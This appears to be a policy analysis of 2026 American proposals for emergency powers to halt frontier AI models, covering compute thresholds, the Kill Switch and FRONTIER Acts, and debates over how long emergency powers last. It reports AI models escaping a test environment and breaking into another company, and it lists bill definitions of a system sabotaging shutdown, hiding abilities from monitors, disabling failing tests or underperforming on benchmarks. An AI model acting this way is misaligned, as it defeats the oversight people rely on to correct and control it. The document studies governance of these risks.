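A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Better training methods let developers achieve the same abilities with less compute, so some dangerous models fall below the threshold. The largest training runs also keep growing, so the threshold covers more models that are well behind the frontier.

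Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Soon after that, a model with this ability would fall below even the EU's threshold.

It is reasonable to assume that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, though the best-known evidence for this is getting old. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that this compute halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold fall each year. At the rates in that range, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could be matched two years later with between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate covers pretraining, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. The faster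 improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 suggests that thresholds may now become outdated more quickly, but some of that improvement may have come from larger training runs.

Belfield put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ possible by 2030. Such a run would use 2,000 times as much compute as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Belfield therefore expects thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only a few systems. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold would eventually cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply.

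Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. Legislators worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, should lower it as training methods improve. Those worried about unknown abilities in the newest models should raise it as those models grow. SB 53 takes the second approach. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates needed to keep the definition at the frontier, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might also become dangerous, but left them to future laws. The legislature must also approve any change to the threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset it by regulation.

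New training methods can also make the compute count misleading. Ball observes that many thresholds written before reasoning models existed would have missed those models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. SB 53 partly solves this by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unlike the AI Act's preamble, it doesn't expressly count the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

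Ball would rather regulate companies than models, partly because developers update their models almost weekly. SB 53's revenue test is a step in that direction, but the law's fines apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. A research company that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would have to report incidents but would not face those fines.

### Measuring research that speeds itself up

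None of these thresholds measures how much AI is speeding up AI research. SB 53 lists some useful qualities for any updated definition: it should be simple, developers should be able to tell early whether it covers them, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Training compute meets all three criteria well, but two companies with equally large models could use them very differently. Other metrics are more relevant to the test case but harder to verify.

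| Metric | Who can measure it | How a developer could game it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, with checks by data-centre auditors | Train a smaller model on a larger one's answers | Misses better methods and how the company uses the model |
| Benchmark scores | Outside testers with access to the model | Train on the questions, or make the model underperform | Test tasks are narrower than real research |
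| Share of research automated | Mostly the developer | Redefine the tasks, or have a person approve each one | A small counting error can hide a large speed-up |
| Speed of progress | The developer, or outsiders for released models | Choose a flattering measure or starting date | Shows the change late and doesn't explain its cause |

The share of research automated can be an especially misleading measure. Suppose AI instantly does a share s of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Automating half the work only doubles the pace, but automating 90 per cent makes research 10 times as fast, and 95 per cent makes it 20 times as fast. An error of a few percentage points therefore matters most when progress is fastest. For the sixfold speed-up in the test case, AI would have to do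 at least 83 per cent of the work, assuming nothing else had changed.

Developers can also dispute what counts as automated. California's November recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as a model designing its successor "without human input". If a law used that definition, a company might avoid the cap by having an employee approve each design.

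Speed of progress is closest to what the official wants to know, but a company may speed up just because it has bought more chips. A better measure would be how long the company takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed result, such as training a model to a set score. Larger training runs alone would not improve this measure, though extra chips might still help by allowing more experiments. Outside testers could repeat the final training run to confirm the result.

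Any of these metrics would be more reliable if the government could check it. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year as part of a plan to help the government understand and respond to automated AI research.

### Using a number to open an inquiry

A law can use a numerical threshold to start an inquiry and leave the final decision to an official's judgement. The EU's threshold works somewhat like this. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

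The EU's code of practice applies a similar idea during development. Zhang and colleagues describe "trigger points", such as a given amount of training compute or a new stage of development, at which developers carry out lighter evaluations. Developers must also define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached and estimate when they might pass it. These estimates could give officials evidence of a trend long before an emergency.

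This combination makes sense because a mistaken halt does more harm than a mistaken inquiry. Suppose two metrics each miss 30 per cent of real dangers and give false alarms in 10 per cent of safe cases, and that their errors are independent. If crossing either threshold can open an inquiry, officials miss only 9 per cent of real dangers. The false alarm rate rises to 19 per cent, which is probably acceptable for an inquiry. If crossing both thresholds automatically triggered a halt, the false alarm rate would fall to 1 per cent, but 51 per cent of real dangers would not trigger one. It would be better for an official to weigh both metrics alongside other evidence before ordering a halt. In practice, the errors probably wouldn't be independent, since the same company might supply both measurements.

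A law that combines a numerical threshold with official discretion can still fail if a developer stays just below the number or stops measuring. The law would need to require regular measurements by a fixed method and let officials open an inquiry on other grounds, such as an employee's report. It would also need a deadline for the official's decision, because a fast-moving danger could cause harm before a long inquiry ends.

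Suppose a law required developers to notify the government whenever the time they needed for a standard round of improvements halved. In the test case, the first notice would have come when a round took six months. At that pace, the developer would complete about a third of a round during a 60-day inquiry. If officials started the same inquiry only after learning that a round took two months, the developer would complete a whole round before they decided anything.

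## Emergency stop powers in the American proposals of 2026

California and New York require developers to report dangerous incidents, but neither state's law lets an official stop the work. Pressure for such a power grew in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. On 23 July, members of both parties introduced two bills in the House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Other members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic later made their own proposals. None of the bills or proposals had become law by 5 December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

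### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make large developers keep a working means of stopping their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident has occurred". Four kinds of event count, if they happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

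- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct by a system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which means that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

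The sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, described the power more broadly than the bill does. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) said that the government could slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's wording, the Secretary could not act against a system that was merely capable of catastrophe, however strong the evidence, until an incident had occurred.

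After an incident, though, the harm need not be catastrophic, and three of the four kinds of incident require no harm at all. For example, a coding agent that disables a failing test to make its work look finished has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. The main protection against a shutdown over something so minor is the requirement that the order be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.

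The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the part about building shutdown mechanisms. When writing rules for those mechanisms, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated responses to a credible risk, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or returning to an earlier version. A developer might therefore have to build tools for responding to a danger at a stage when the Secretary could not yet order it to use them.

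It is also unclear whether the July incident would have qualified, even though Lieu and Moran cited it as a reason for the bill. The bill excludes structured testing, and OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models left the controlled environment.

A developer that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue. The bill doesn't specify how closely the judges should examine the evidence, so they would probably ask only whether the decision was arbitrary. Disobeying an order can cost up to $20 million a day.

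Orders have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to lift one after the developer fixes the problem. The developer could argue that an old order was no longer proportionate, but it would have to persuade the Secretary or a court. Orders to clear a dangerous mine have no expiry date either, but they usually concern a visible hazard, and an inspector can confirm that it has gone.

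### Does the Kill Switch Act cover an unreleased model?

Only a "covered entity" can receive an order. To qualify, a company must operate a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. It must also offer that technology to third parties and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not cover a company that had never offered a model to outsiders, regardless of what its model could do.

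The answer is less clear for a company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one to itself. The model it sells would make it a covered entity, and the definition of an incident covers any system above the computing threshold, released or not, so the Secretary could argue that an incident inside the laboratory was enough. The company would reply that the bill concerns the technology it sells, and could quote Lieu's office, which described future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". The Secretary might be able to settle the question by regulation, since the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions.

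### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary act before harm occurs. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This wording expressly covers models that are never released. Emergency orders have no revenue test, so a research company with no customers could be subject to an order if it had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

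The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the harm could be some way off, as in the federal waste cases. A developer would object that every existing risk is present, so this reading gives "imminent" almost no effect. Judges try to avoid readings that leave a statute's words without effect, so a court might still require the harm to be reasonably close.

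The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before that, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the risk left no time. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would require a written finding that included its factual basis, and the department would also have to apply any relevant methods it had published for assessing models. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

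The developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order and get a decision within 30 days of applying. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending suppliers, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the standard would be the second-lowest on the ladder of evidence standards.

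The department would have to give the developer all the information behind the order. The hearing provision has no exception for classified evidence, so officials with secret intelligence might have to reveal it or make their case without it. The developer would be better informed than most of the Chinese companies that challenged the Pentagon were, but the hearing would be before the Secretary or someone the Secretary chose.

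No court could review the evidence for a provisional order until a final order replaced it. Until then, a developer could only argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. The developer might point out that the mine operators in *Hodel* could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. Once an order was final, the federal trial court in Washington could set it aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

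The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In July, LawAI criticised the government for restricting Fable with improvised powers and no due process, and called for legislation as soon as possible. The FRONTIER Act would address much of that criticism, but officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason for a restriction. The clause might not have stopped Lutnick's June letter, for example, because the letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence.

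The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models and doesn't override stronger state laws. The other lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised bill.

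### An official's order or a judge's

Under both July bills, an official orders the halt and the developer goes to court afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed to lawmakers that the government go to court first. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency or officer could suspend its development, deployment or internal use.

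The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report any such risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. TechCrunch questioned how the draft would keep that money from influencing the evaluators.

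Anthropic has an interest in making halts harder to order, since a letter from the department took two of its models offline in June. But its proposal addresses a weakness in the other bills. A judge has less reason than a Commerce Secretary to favour or punish a particular company, and would normally hear the company's explanation before stopping its work.

Requiring a court order would delay an emergency stop. A judge also has no technical staff and may be reluctant to stop a multibillion-dollar project because of a forecast. Under existing American law, a mine inspector can order a mine cleared immediately, while OSHA has to ask a judge to close a workplace.

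Whether an official should act before a judge rules depends on how likely a catastrophe is during the wait. Suppose that a mistaken 45-day halt would cost $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If each further week of work carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, waiting a week for a judge costs $1 billion on average. The wait is worthwhile if the judge would correctly refuse more than one request in five. If the weekly chance is one in a hundred, the wait costs $10 billion on average, which is more than the mistaken halt would cost, so the official should act first.

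A law could combine the two by letting an official order a halt for perhaps 10 days and requiring a judge's approval to extend it. The FRONTIER Act does almost the reverse, because it keeps judges from reviewing the evidence when it is weakest. The Kill Switch Act doesn't delay court review, so a developer could ask the D.C. Circuit to suspend an order on the first day, although that court refused a similar request from Anthropic in April.

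### Safety standards, approval and limits on pace

Other proposals would rely less on emergency orders. The SAFE AI Act would create federal safety standards and put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal use and release. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft existed by 4 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger".

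Hashim and colleagues say the draft is also the first of these federal bills to directly address the pace of AI research. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

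Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the Trump administration's informal arrangement a basis in law. Independent organisations would test the models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, want Congress to temporarily pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If the pause were law, officials would not need to show that a particular company was dangerous. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults said development should be paused. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders recently "declared a national emergency" over AI. However, only a president's declaration can activate emergency powers.

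Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce another kill switch bill in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that neither Kennedy's bill nor Sanders's had a timetable for a vote.

In November, California Governor Newsom's administration recommended an emergency shutdown power and a cap on recursive self-improvement. The legislature would have to enact them. Even the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act might have allowed both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) described the state requirements the Act would block as those on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The clause that made the Act's emergency procedure exclusive applied only to federal officials.

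### The proposals compared

The table compares the stop powers. A dash marks points that the less detailed proposals leave open, as described by Bot Mutiny and Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence standard | Who decides | Review | Duration | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | None stated | Homeland Security Secretary | Petition to the Secretary; D.C. Circuit | No limit | Uncertain, and only if the company also sells a large model |
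| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Commerce Secretary | Departmental hearing; court review of final orders | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from three sources | — | Federal judge | — | — | Probably |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | — | Commerce Secretary | — | — | Probably, since testing covers internal use |
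| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | — | Commerce Department regulator | — | Until approval | Not through the approval rule |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | None beyond the law itself | None needed | Congress | Constitutional challenge | Temporary pause, lasting ban | Yes |
| California's recommendations | An emergency, or recursive self-improvement | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle | Yes, under the cap |

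### The test case under each proposal

The official in the test case has records of faster research, but no victims, no release and no incident. Under the Kill Switch Act, the speed-up alone could not justify an order. The official could use the bill's subpoena power to look for an incident, since a model that has run thousands of experiments may well have got around a restriction at some point. If the official found one and the developer were a covered entity, the Secretary could order the developer to stop running the model, which would remove the model from the research. But the order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a minor one would not justify a long halt. The developer could also argue that the incident was a pretext, because the real reason for the order would be the speed-up.

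The FRONTIER Act gives the official a better chance of imposing a halt. Faster research isn't a catastrophic risk in itself, so the official would need to show that it could lead to one, for instance because the model was getting better at cyberattacks or at evading its developer's controls. A preliminary determination might rest largely on trend evidence, which no court could review at first. A provisional order would set the developer back by up to three-quarters of a round of improvements. One final order could extend the halt to 135 days, or more than two rounds.

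The order would automatically cover later models trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs. It might not cover a successor that the halted model helped design but not train, so the official would need to name that successor too. The developer might still argue that a model early in its training is not yet a frontier model, because it has not used 10²⁶ operations.

Anthropic's draft would require the official to make the same connection to a listed danger and convince a judge that the risk was imminent. The developer could explain its records before any order was issued. If the charts were its only evidence, the government would probably lose, and no other agency could intervene.

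The SAFE AI Act's emergency power has a similar problem, since a trend is poor evidence of an "immediate" danger. The Act's limits on capability growth suit the case much better because they target the speed-up directly. But at its current pace, the developer could complete nine rounds in 18 months. The MONITOR Act's approval rule wouldn't apply until the developer wanted to release something.

Sanders and Casar's pause would stop the developer without requiring any evidence about its research, but it would also stop rivals whose research had not sped up. California's cap would be more precise than the pause if legislators closed the loophole for designs that an employee approves.

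A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would help provide evidence. As the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it, the bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. Developers would find CAISI's measurements harder to dismiss than a leaked chart, and the government could use them to compare companies.

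### Arguments over the bills

Supporters of a stop power want Congress to settle the rules before a crisis. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Lieu's office that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust powerful systems more if somebody can stop them. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that voters want the capability to exist, but weaker evidence of who they think should be allowed to use it.

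A shutdown could cause harm if hospitals or utilities depend on the model. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown mechanisms, but not when issuing emergency orders. A developer could still argue that an order which cut off hospitals was disproportionate. Congress could avoid that argument by requiring the Secretary to check whether hospitals or utilities depend on the model before ordering a shutdown, or to allow time for a switch to a backup.

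Some critics think the triggers are too high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, welcomes the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules but objects that its strongest powers apply only to risks at the level of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model that repeatedly escapes from its test environment might never reach that level. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add containment language after the OpenAI incident. A containment rule could require a developer to fix its test environment without anyone having to predict a catastrophe.

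Others doubt that emergency orders are enough. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked for binding government safety standards and for independent evaluations before companies use models internally. Such evaluations would give officials evidence earlier than an incident report could. In separate policy recommendations, ARI accepts that private assessors could eventually do much of this work, but wants the government to keep the power to act when they fail.

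Senators had not agreed on how large the government's role should be. According to Bot Mutiny, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in October, while Democrat Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to do more of the reviewing itself.

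## Democratic justification and the persistence of emergency powers

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a final order halting a model would last 90 days, but the Commerce Secretary could keep renewing it. Critics argue that governments seldom give up all the powers they take in a crisis, so the law should require strong evidence before officials can take them. Defenders reply that a government forced to wait for strong evidence will act late and then overreact. Some historical evidence supports each side.

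### The ratchet effect

The best-known form of the critics' argument is the ratchet effect, which the economist Robert Higgs described in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He claimed that government grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not back to its earlier size. According to Higgs's *Government Growth*, American government spending rose from 7.5 per cent of GDP in 1913 to 12.1 per cent in 1920, just after the First World War. It was 19.7 per cent in 1937, during the Depression, and 27 per cent in 1960.

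Higgs accepts that much of the wartime growth was temporary but gives several reasons why some of it lasted. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) points out that some emergency agencies keep operating, some emergency laws stay in force, and judges follow crisis rulings in normal times. Officials and outside interests that gained from the crisis work to keep what they won. Above all, the public gets used to a larger government. The F. A. Hayek Program, a research group at George Mason University, stresses that on this theory a crisis alone doesn't guarantee expansion, because prevailing beliefs about government can hold it back.

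The history of American sanctions law fits the theory well. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to control commerce with wartime enemies. It extended the Act to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s, and presidents later used it to discourage gold hoarding and tax imports. As Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, congressional investigators then found that emergency rule had not formally ended in over four decades. To limit these powers, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act and IEEPA. President Trump later used IEEPA to impose tariffs until the Supreme Court stopped him in February 2026.

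The June 2026 order against Anthropic followed the same pattern on a small scale. The controls lasted 18 days, but the company's three commitments to the government remained in place after the controls ended. OpenAI also found it hard to treat a supposedly voluntary review as optional. One episode is weak evidence, though, and officials may simply have become more worried about the models.

*Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) describes a study that extends the theory to rivalry between countries. In the study, which covers American and Chinese foreign policy, each government's expansion created a crisis for the other, leaving little chance for either to pull back. If the US government took control of a leading AI developer, the Chinese government might treat that as an emergency of its own.

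### Evidence that powers recede

The law professors Posner and Vermeule made the best-known reply in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They argued that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling, and that it makes implausible assumptions about people's rationality, since legislators would hesitate to grant a power they expected to become permanent. They thought long-term changes in technology and population explained the growth of presidential power better than repeated emergencies did. They added that the theory's proponents overlook opposite trends, such as the expansion of individual rights.

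Sweden is an awkward case in Higgs's own table. It stayed out of both world wars, yet its government spending rose from 10.4 per cent of GDP in 1913 to 64.1 per cent in 1996, a bigger increase than in any of the other five countries listed. Higgs does count the Depression as a crisis, and agrees that industrialisation and wider voting rights also enlarged governments. Hall and Yonk report that the number of federal employees grew from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, but the US population more than doubled, so the federal workforce shrank relative to the country. Neither spending nor staff numbers measure the power to stop a company's work, because using that power costs little and needs few officials.

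Some emergency powers have also been withdrawn. Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse, Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty for AI developers, and the Supreme Court ended the pandemic eviction ban. But the former judge Michael McConnell argues in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that executive power grew after September 2001 and has only expanded since.

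The complaint about a missing mechanism is too strong, because surviving agencies and precedents are mechanisms. They explain why a power might last, but not why courts, elections and budget cuts would fail to reduce it. Vermeule (2008) later framed the issue more usefully, accepting that executives usually gain authority in emergencies and asking whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. A government might reasonably want more power over AI models as they become more capable, with or without an emergency, so a power that outlasts a crisis does not always mean that something has gone wrong.

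### How long declared emergencies last

Records of declared national emergencies give a more direct test. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* listed 89 declarations made between November 1979 and July 2025. Presidents renewed at least 44 of them in the year to late June 2026. More than half of these were over ten years old, and the oldest dated from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Casey and colleagues found that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade. They also reported that some experts regard the annual renewal as a formality, and that Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency before 2023.

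Presidents can use old emergency declarations for new purposes. The emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign hacking later became part of the legal basis for President Biden's AI order, and President Trump renewed the emergency in March 2026.

These figures exaggerate the danger of a permanent halt to AI research. Of the 24 renewed emergencies that were more than ten years old, 22 involved IEEPA, which is used mainly to sanction foreigners. A long-running freeze on a foreign official's bank account is weak evidence of how long a government would keep an American company closed. Counting only emergencies that are still in force also overstates how long a typical one lasts. Presidents or Congress had ended more than 30 of the 89, although some of those were replaced by a new declaration on the same subject. The declaration after Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks and the one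 for Covid-19 about three years. But domestic emergencies can persist too. The one declared after the attacks of September 2001 is still in force.

The number of powers a declaration can unlock is also large. In 2019 the Brennan Center counted 136, of which 13 required a declaration by Congress. Its list had reached 150 by July 2025, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Some of that increase may reflect better research rather than new laws. Most of the powers have nothing to do with AI, and some are minor, such as waiving rules on dumping garbage at sea.

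About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) scores these provisions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so, then compares the scores with deaths from natural disasters, adjusting for the severity of each disaster. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages, and human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

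The correlation may have other causes, since countries with weak institutions might both write sweeping emergency clauses and cope badly with earthquakes. The scores also rate constitutional texts, whereas American emergency powers come mostly from ordinary statutes. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that governments with more emergency power protect people better.

In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson attributes the persistence of emergency powers more to constitutional design than to weak politicians or timid judges. Many laws set conditions for declaring an emergency but few for ending one. Israel, for example, has been in a declared state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament routinely renews it.

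### What democratic justification requires

A government that stops a company's research in the public's name owes a justification to the public as well as a legal one to the company. The public can reasonably expect it to have a legislature's permission beforehand, give public reasons, treat similar firms alike and answer for the decision afterwards, though each of these requirements makes the official's task harder.

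**Prior authorisation.** If Congress has defined the danger in advance, officials need evidence of that particular danger. Proof that research has sped up is not enough if the statute requires a threat to life. Early American presidents sometimes acted in a crisis without permission, according to Casey and colleagues, knowingly risking impeachment and personal lawsuits. Congress decided later whether to ratify their actions or cover their liability. In the First World War, President Wilson asked Congress for authority first, and it passed 22 statutes in 1916 and 1917 that let him take control of private property. A president could still halt a training run, admit that no statute clearly allowed it, and ask Congress for approval. But presidents now have immunity from damages claims over official acts, so they would risk much less than early presidents did.

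Opinion polls suggest that Congress would have public support for creating a stop power. In a September 2026 poll reported by Klaassen and Frazier, half of American adults wanted AI development paused, and six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity". The poll followed a summer of incidents involving rogue AI agents, so some of the worry may fade. The answers also can't replace a finding about a particular company. A moderate risk of something happening someday would fail most legal tests of imminence, and a person who wants every developer to pause might object to the government stopping only one.

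**Public reasons.** Officials must have evidence that is strong enough and that they can disclose. Suppose the official in the test case has the company's research records, an intelligence report about a plan to steal the model, and a test in which the model wrote a working cyberattack. The official might be able to publish only a summary of the records, a vague warning about theft, and a statement that the model failed a test. The public would see a much weaker case than the official did. *Manufactured Emergencies*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, argues that emergencies free presidents from having to build political support beforehand, and that some presidents have cited the need for secrecy and speed to avoid consulting Congress.

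Technical evidence is also hard for the public to judge. The government could publish a chart of pretraining loss, but few voters could tell whether a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 should worry them, and experts disagree about what caused the recent acceleration. An independent panel could examine the evidence and publish its conclusions, including any dissent. Most people would still have to trust the panel, so its members should not depend on the government or the developers for their income.

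To justify stopping only one firm, the government needs to know about the others. If five companies are training comparable models and officials have records from only one, they can't show that the one they stopped is the most dangerous. The UK Treasury lost the *Bank Mellat* case partly because it couldn't explain why it had singled out one Iranian bank. The government might not have time to collect comparable measurements from all five companies before acting. A law could let officials act first against the danger they know about, provided they examined the rivals within a month or so.

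An inquiry after a halt would ask whether the danger had been real. If the halt worked, there may be no harm to point to, and the company can claim there never would have been any. Officials could protect themselves by recording specific predictions when they sign the order, for example that without a halt the next version would be able to break into power company networks by March. Testers could later check some predictions by studying the halted model in isolation or examining what happened at rival firms. Recording predictions would also force officials to say exactly what they expect, which is harder than giving general warnings of grave risks.

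### The case for a high threshold

Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fears about AI could "normalize the invocation of emergency powers" before any emergency has happened. This concern is serious when the evidence for an emergency is a trend, because AI models, unlike a hurricane, will probably keep developing for years, and an official who wanted to renew an order would always have new trend data to justify it.

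American presidents have been declaring emergencies more often. They declared about seven per four-year term from 1981 until the start of Trump's second term, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists nine from the start of that term on 20 January 2025 to the end of July. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

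*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) gives a clear example of misused emergency powers. When Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall, unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low and Congress had repeatedly refused the money. Trump said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." A demanding legal trigger and a court willing to enforce it would have made that declaration much harder to defend.

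A low threshold also makes it easier to punish a company that officials dislike. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic, and the June order did not restrict other companies' models. If almost any frontier model meets the trigger, the choice of which company to stop becomes political.

Posner and Vermeule would dispute how much a stricter court could help, because they argue in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democracy is no more likely to fail in an emergency than at other times, and that judges are worse at correcting such failures during one. The Anthropic litigation partly supports their doubts about judges, since two courts looked at the same dispute and disagreed about the motive. But Lin's court did uncover a weak memorandum and a mistaken belief about remote access. Neither would have mattered much under a law that let officials act on bare suspicion.

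### The cost of waiting

Defenders of a lower threshold worry that mild measures will no longer work by the time the evidence is strong. In the test case, when a round of improvements took six months, officials might have needed only to see the records and test the model. Now that a round takes two months, they might have to limit how much computing power the model uses for its own experiments. If a rule meant to protect companies from drastic measures makes officials wait until a test shows that the model can escape its developer's controls, copies may already be running in several data centres, and only a broad shutdown or a seizure would work.

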